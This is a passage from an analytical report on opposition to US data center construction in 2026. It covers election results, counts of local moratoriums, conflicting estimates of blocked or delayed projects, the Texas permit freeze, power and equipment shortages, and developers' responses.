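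It is much harder to establish whether the issue decided any of these races. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. This would suggest that boosters were more likely to lose only if they were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats. The defeated members probably also held the most competitive seats, and Democrats did well almost everywhere. By Bonatesta's count, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats as of two days after the election.

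Several of the defeated Republicans had tried to protect residents from the effects of data centers. Gabe Evans sponsored the federal Ratepayer Protection Act, Jon Husted had a similar bill in the Senate, and Rob Bresnahan wanted to tie tax credits to agreements with host communities. Newsweek counts all three as boosters. Voters either judged their proposals too weak or voted mainly on other issues.

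Candidates who promised limits also lost, because in many states both sides promised them. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) covers 20 nominees for governor in ten states with large construction plans. Nine wanted a pause on new construction and the other eleven wanted conditions, with an even split between the parties, so at least ten candidates who favored limits had to lose. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott lost after his administration had halted grid connections and environmental permits for data centers. None of the 20 simply welcomed the industry, so the results can't show how such a candidate would have done.

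The elections will change policy even if data centers did not decide them. Democrats won control of the North Carolina House, where HB 1063 never left committee under the Republicans. The bill's sponsors can reintroduce it in 2027 with their party setting the House agenda, though control of the state Senate was still undecided on November 5. Democrats also won the Texas House, which makes a state law overriding San Marcos's ban less likely.

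### How many local moratoriums there are

Counts of local moratoriums rose so quickly in 2026 that figures a few weeks apart can look contradictory. The investment newsletter Interconnected, which published *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble*, keeps a public tracker that showed 55 active moratoriums in April and 183 by August. Korolov's August 4 article cites 127 from what appears to be the same tracker. By October, the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

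Local efforts to pause construction have spread, though some of the increase may come from better tracking. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. It describes most of these measures as pauses to write development standards. The Tom's Hardware headline calls them all bans, which makes them sound more permanent than they are.

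Many governments adopted moratoriums when they had no specific data center proposal to consider. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives several examples. Harpersville, Alabama, paused data centers for six months after developers approached neighboring communities. Superior, Wisconsin, paused them for a year after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of concerns about its water supply.

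A moratorium of this kind doesn't stop any construction when it passes, but it rules out the county for developers choosing their next site, and it takes effect before anyone has acquired vested rights. Counting moratoriums can't measure this effect, because it consists of applications that developers never file.

### Reconciling $64 billion and 2.3 GW

Estimates of how much construction opponents have stopped range from very large to very small. The most repeated figure, $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed, comes from the first report by Data Center Watch, a group that tracks opposition to data centers and now sells some of its research. For the period from May 2024 to March 2025, Data Center Watch counted about $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones.

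In August 2026, McGuireWoods repeated the $64 billion figure and attributed it to bans and restrictions by more than 100 local governments. Most of those measures came after March 2025 and can't have caused it. The figure is also out of date. According to Korolov, Data Center Watch found that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Headlines about its report on the second quarter put the value at $68 billion.

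If that comparison is sound, the value of disrupted projects fell by almost half while the number of moratoriums was rising fast. This is possible because a few very large proposals can dominate a quarter's total, which is one reason to be careful about measuring the opposition's strength in dollars.

The estimate at the other end of the range comes from Maya Barkin, an analyst at SemiAnalysis. In October 2026 the firm reported that about 21 gigawatts (GW) of planned data centers were in areas with local moratoriums, but that only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW, were likely to be delayed. A September estimate had put the likely delays at 1.5 GW out of about 20 GW. The firm expected 38 GW to come online in 2027.

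Barkin's method was to go through the projects one at a time. For each one, the questions are roughly these:

1. Does the moratorium cover the site? A county's pause usually leaves out land inside a town.
2. Does it suspend an approval that the project still needs? A developer with vested rights or a building permit can continue.
3. Will the pause still be in force when the developer needs that approval? A six-month halt does nothing to a project that needs its next permit in a year.

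A project faces a delay only if it meets every one of these conditions. About 89% of the capacity in the affected areas missed at least one, which fits the long list of exemptions in North Carolina's moratorium statute.

The rival estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $64 billion | May 2024 to March 2025 | Announced projects that local opposition blocked or delayed |
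| $130 billion, at least 75 projects | First quarter of 2026 | The same |
| 1.5 GW of about 20 GW | As of September 2026 | Planned capacity that local restrictions will probably delay |
| 2.3 GW of about 21 GW, three projects | As of October 2026 | The same, without Texas's freeze on state permits |

The 300 MW project on farmland shows how both kinds of estimate can be right. At the price per megawatt of the Janesville proposal, it would cost about $3 billion. If the developer announces it and then leaves because the town board refuses to rezone the land, a tracker of local opposition can fairly record $3 billion of blocked investment. SemiAnalysis might record nothing, because it treats most projects as speculative until they have at least two of land, a source of power and permits. If the developer then builds the same data center in the next county, the country loses no capacity even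 though the town blocked a $3 billion project.

Far more data centers are announced than become firm projects. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that in April the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, over 87% of them from data centers. Record demand in Texas is about 85 GW. Most of the requested data centers will never be built, with or without opposition, so a county that refuses one may be blocking a project that would have failed anyway.

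Dollar figures are also a poor guide to size, because some announcements include the computers and others cover only the buildings and power equipment. At the Janesville price, $64 billion would pay for 6.4 GW. If that sum also had to cover Nvidia's products, which the company estimates at about $35 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 1.4 GW.

"Blocked or delayed" also combines very different losses. More than two-thirds of the $64 billion was for delayed projects, some of which may already be running. A six-month delay to a $10 billion campus adds $10 billion to the total, the same as a permanent cancellation. Accurate reporting would list blocked and delayed projects separately and give the period, as in "opponents blocked $18 billion of announced projects between May 2024 and March 2025".

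### What the lower estimate misses

SemiAnalysis's estimate is the better guide to near-term construction because the firm reviewed individual projects, but it probably understates the opposition's effect. The 2.3 GW includes only delays from moratoriums, and not refused rezonings, lawsuits or hearings that slow a permit, all of which Data Center Watch can count.

The firm's strict standard for a real project also leaves out opponents' early victories. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed Maine's vetoed moratorium because the state had less than 5 MW of data centers planned. But the developer at the former Loring air base had an agreement for another 24 MW, and the $550 million project in Jay had several permits, though apparently neither met the firm's standard. If the moratorium had become law and ended both projects, Jay would have lost its best prospect for the old mill, but the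 national forecast would not have changed.

SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to technology companies and investors, so it has an interest in presenting rival data as naive. This doesn't justify rejecting its figures, since clients who invest billions of dollars based on them would notice large errors. But outsiders can't fully inspect the model behind its confident claim that opposition rarely matters.

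Timing is a further problem. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that it can take more than four years to get from buying land to delivering a data center. Most buildings opening in 2027 received approval before the wave of moratoriums. Barkin and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the top 20 states in 2027 was already under construction. Any projects the opposition blocked in 2026 will mainly reduce the number of openings in later years.

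Barkin and colleagues are less sure about 2028. The firm's model projects 62.2 GW of net additions in the US that year, most of it not yet under construction and close to 30% of it in Texas. Texas's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits to data centers on September 21, after an earlier halt to grid connections. A developer could have avoided the grid halt by building a gas plant on the site, but now that plant can't get a permit either. Barkin and colleagues call a long freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their national forecast.

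One state permit freeze could affect more capacity than 300 local moratoriums. How long the Texas freeze lasts depends partly on who ends it. ERCOT aims to file its audit on December 10, and Abbott could reopen permitting before he leaves office in January. Foxhall (2026) reports in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* that Hinojosa wants a moratorium until the legislature meets in January to pass protections. The freeze would last about eight months if permits stay on hold until the regular session ends on May 31, and almost a year if the state waits for new laws to take effect in late summer.

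### Shortages of power and equipment

Data centers have continued to grow rapidly despite the opposition. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts 50 GW of new data center capacity worldwide in 2027, about as much as the world had built in total through 2024. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024.

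Epoch's figure covers the whole world and counts chips sold, so it can't show whether US towns are slowing construction. Growth fell from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold, but most of the moratoriums came in 2026, too late to explain much of the drop. Growth might still have been faster without the opposition, so the figure doesn't rule out an effect.

Developers were behind schedule before most of the moratoriums existed. The research firm Sightline Climate found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). At that point Sightline knew of only nine cancellations.

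Knuhtsen and colleagues trace many delays to ordinary construction problems. In several metropolitan areas, a grid connection takes 7 to 10 years. Some large manufacturers of electrical equipment have sold their output for the next three or four years, and one transformer part can take three to five years to arrive. The developer of a 300 MW campus that the cloud company Nebius is using in New Jersey planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months. Late deliveries and slow installation of the cooling equipment extended this to 10 or 11 months, which was still fast for the industry.

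In April 2026 a different claim spread through the press, that half of the US data center capacity due that year would be late or canceled. It was based on Sightline data showing that only 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW due in 2026 was under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction on their own sites, and that Sightline's list probably consists mostly of publicly announced projects, which are more likely to be delayed. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its year-end forecast for the largest companies' own sites by only about 1%.

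Opposition and shortages can also make each other worse, as at Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The developers planned to power it with two on-site gas plants and applied for permits that would keep each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just below 250 tons a year, the threshold for a stricter review. The state regulator found that the plants could emit as much as 521 and 388 tons. It received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed its decision by three months.

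In April Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas. The state land office had refused to let the new pipeline cross state land, and FERC began a full review after the developers failed to get a historic preservation sign-off in time. SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029. The residents could not refuse the campus, but their objections delayed it, and its schedule had no room for delay. A developer with a prompt grid connection would have needed neither the gas plants nor the pipeline.

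### How developers respond

Large developers plan for some refusals. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe companies that hold land in several places and increasingly withdraw a proposal before the formal vote, so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a public rejection. They then look for a friendlier county, submit a new design or choose land outside city limits, where they need fewer approvals. This makes the effect of opposition hard to count, because a project that residents defeated appears in the record only as a withdrawn application.

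Moving works less well as restrictions spread. Aton points out that a patchwork of local rules adds time and expense, and that companies find hundreds of local governments harder to lobby than a few statehouses. A one-year pause may be enough to make a company leave if it is in a hurry to open. Breana Wheeler of BREEAM USA, which sets standards for sustainable buildings, told Commercial Property Executive that for the industry a moratorium "might as well be a ban".

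Developers who supply their own power can avoid the wait for a grid connection and answer complaints about electricity bills. Meta agreed to pay to build and run a power plant that the utility Entergy will dedicate to it, and Oracle is supplying batteries to help meet its demand for power from the Michigan utility DTE. But an on-site gas plant pollutes the air and, as with Project Jupiter, gives opponents more permits to contest.

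Companies also pay communities directly. In Quincy, Washington, Microsoft put $31 million into a water reuse system and leases it back to the city for $10 a year. Such payments are most useful when they fix the problem residents are worried about, so a scholarship fund would do little for a town whose wells are running low. Barkin and colleagues expect most conditions politicians now demand, such as water studies and payment for grid upgrades, to raise the cost of projects without stopping them. Amazon and Google have also begun to drop the nondisclosure agreements that kept local officials from discussing projects with residents.

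Some developers sue instead. The developer of a proposed $3.6 billion data center in Lordstown, Ohio, claims that it filed its plan under the existing zoning before the village adopted a ban and then a moratorium. Eco TIP won an exemption in North Carolina with the same kind of argument. A suit can protect a project with a strong claim to vested rights, but it is a poor way to win over a town when the developer will need its cooperation on water and roads for decades.

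Law firms mostly advise clients to avoid reaching that point. Marini told developers to win over neighbors early. McGuireWoods recommends that they commit to clean energy, help draft legislation and have a public affairs plan to "test and shape public opinion". It warns that other states may copy the laws passed in Oklahoma, Tennessee and Florida, and that developers have little time left to influence them. The firm would be paid for much of this work, but its advice fits the evidence, because developers can budget for a rule on who pays for power lines but have nothing to negotiate under a ban.

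Opponents can win even after local officials approve a project. The Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia, one of the country's largest proposals, was to have 37 data centers on a 1,700-acre site near a Civil War battlefield at Manassas. In March 2026, after long litigation, a court voided the zoning, and Compass Datacenters, one of the two developers, abandoned its part. The other, QTS, appealed, and its part is delayed. Knuhtsen and colleagues list Compass's part among proposals with no capacity due in 2026, so its withdrawal did not change their near-term forecast.

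Opponents of a $15 billion AI campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, won a vote in April 2026, when residents passed a measure requiring voter approval for tax incentives above $10 million for data center projects. The measure was reportedly the first of its kind in the country. It applies only to future incentives, so Vantage Data Centers, OpenAI and Oracle continued building the campus on its 1,900-acre site.
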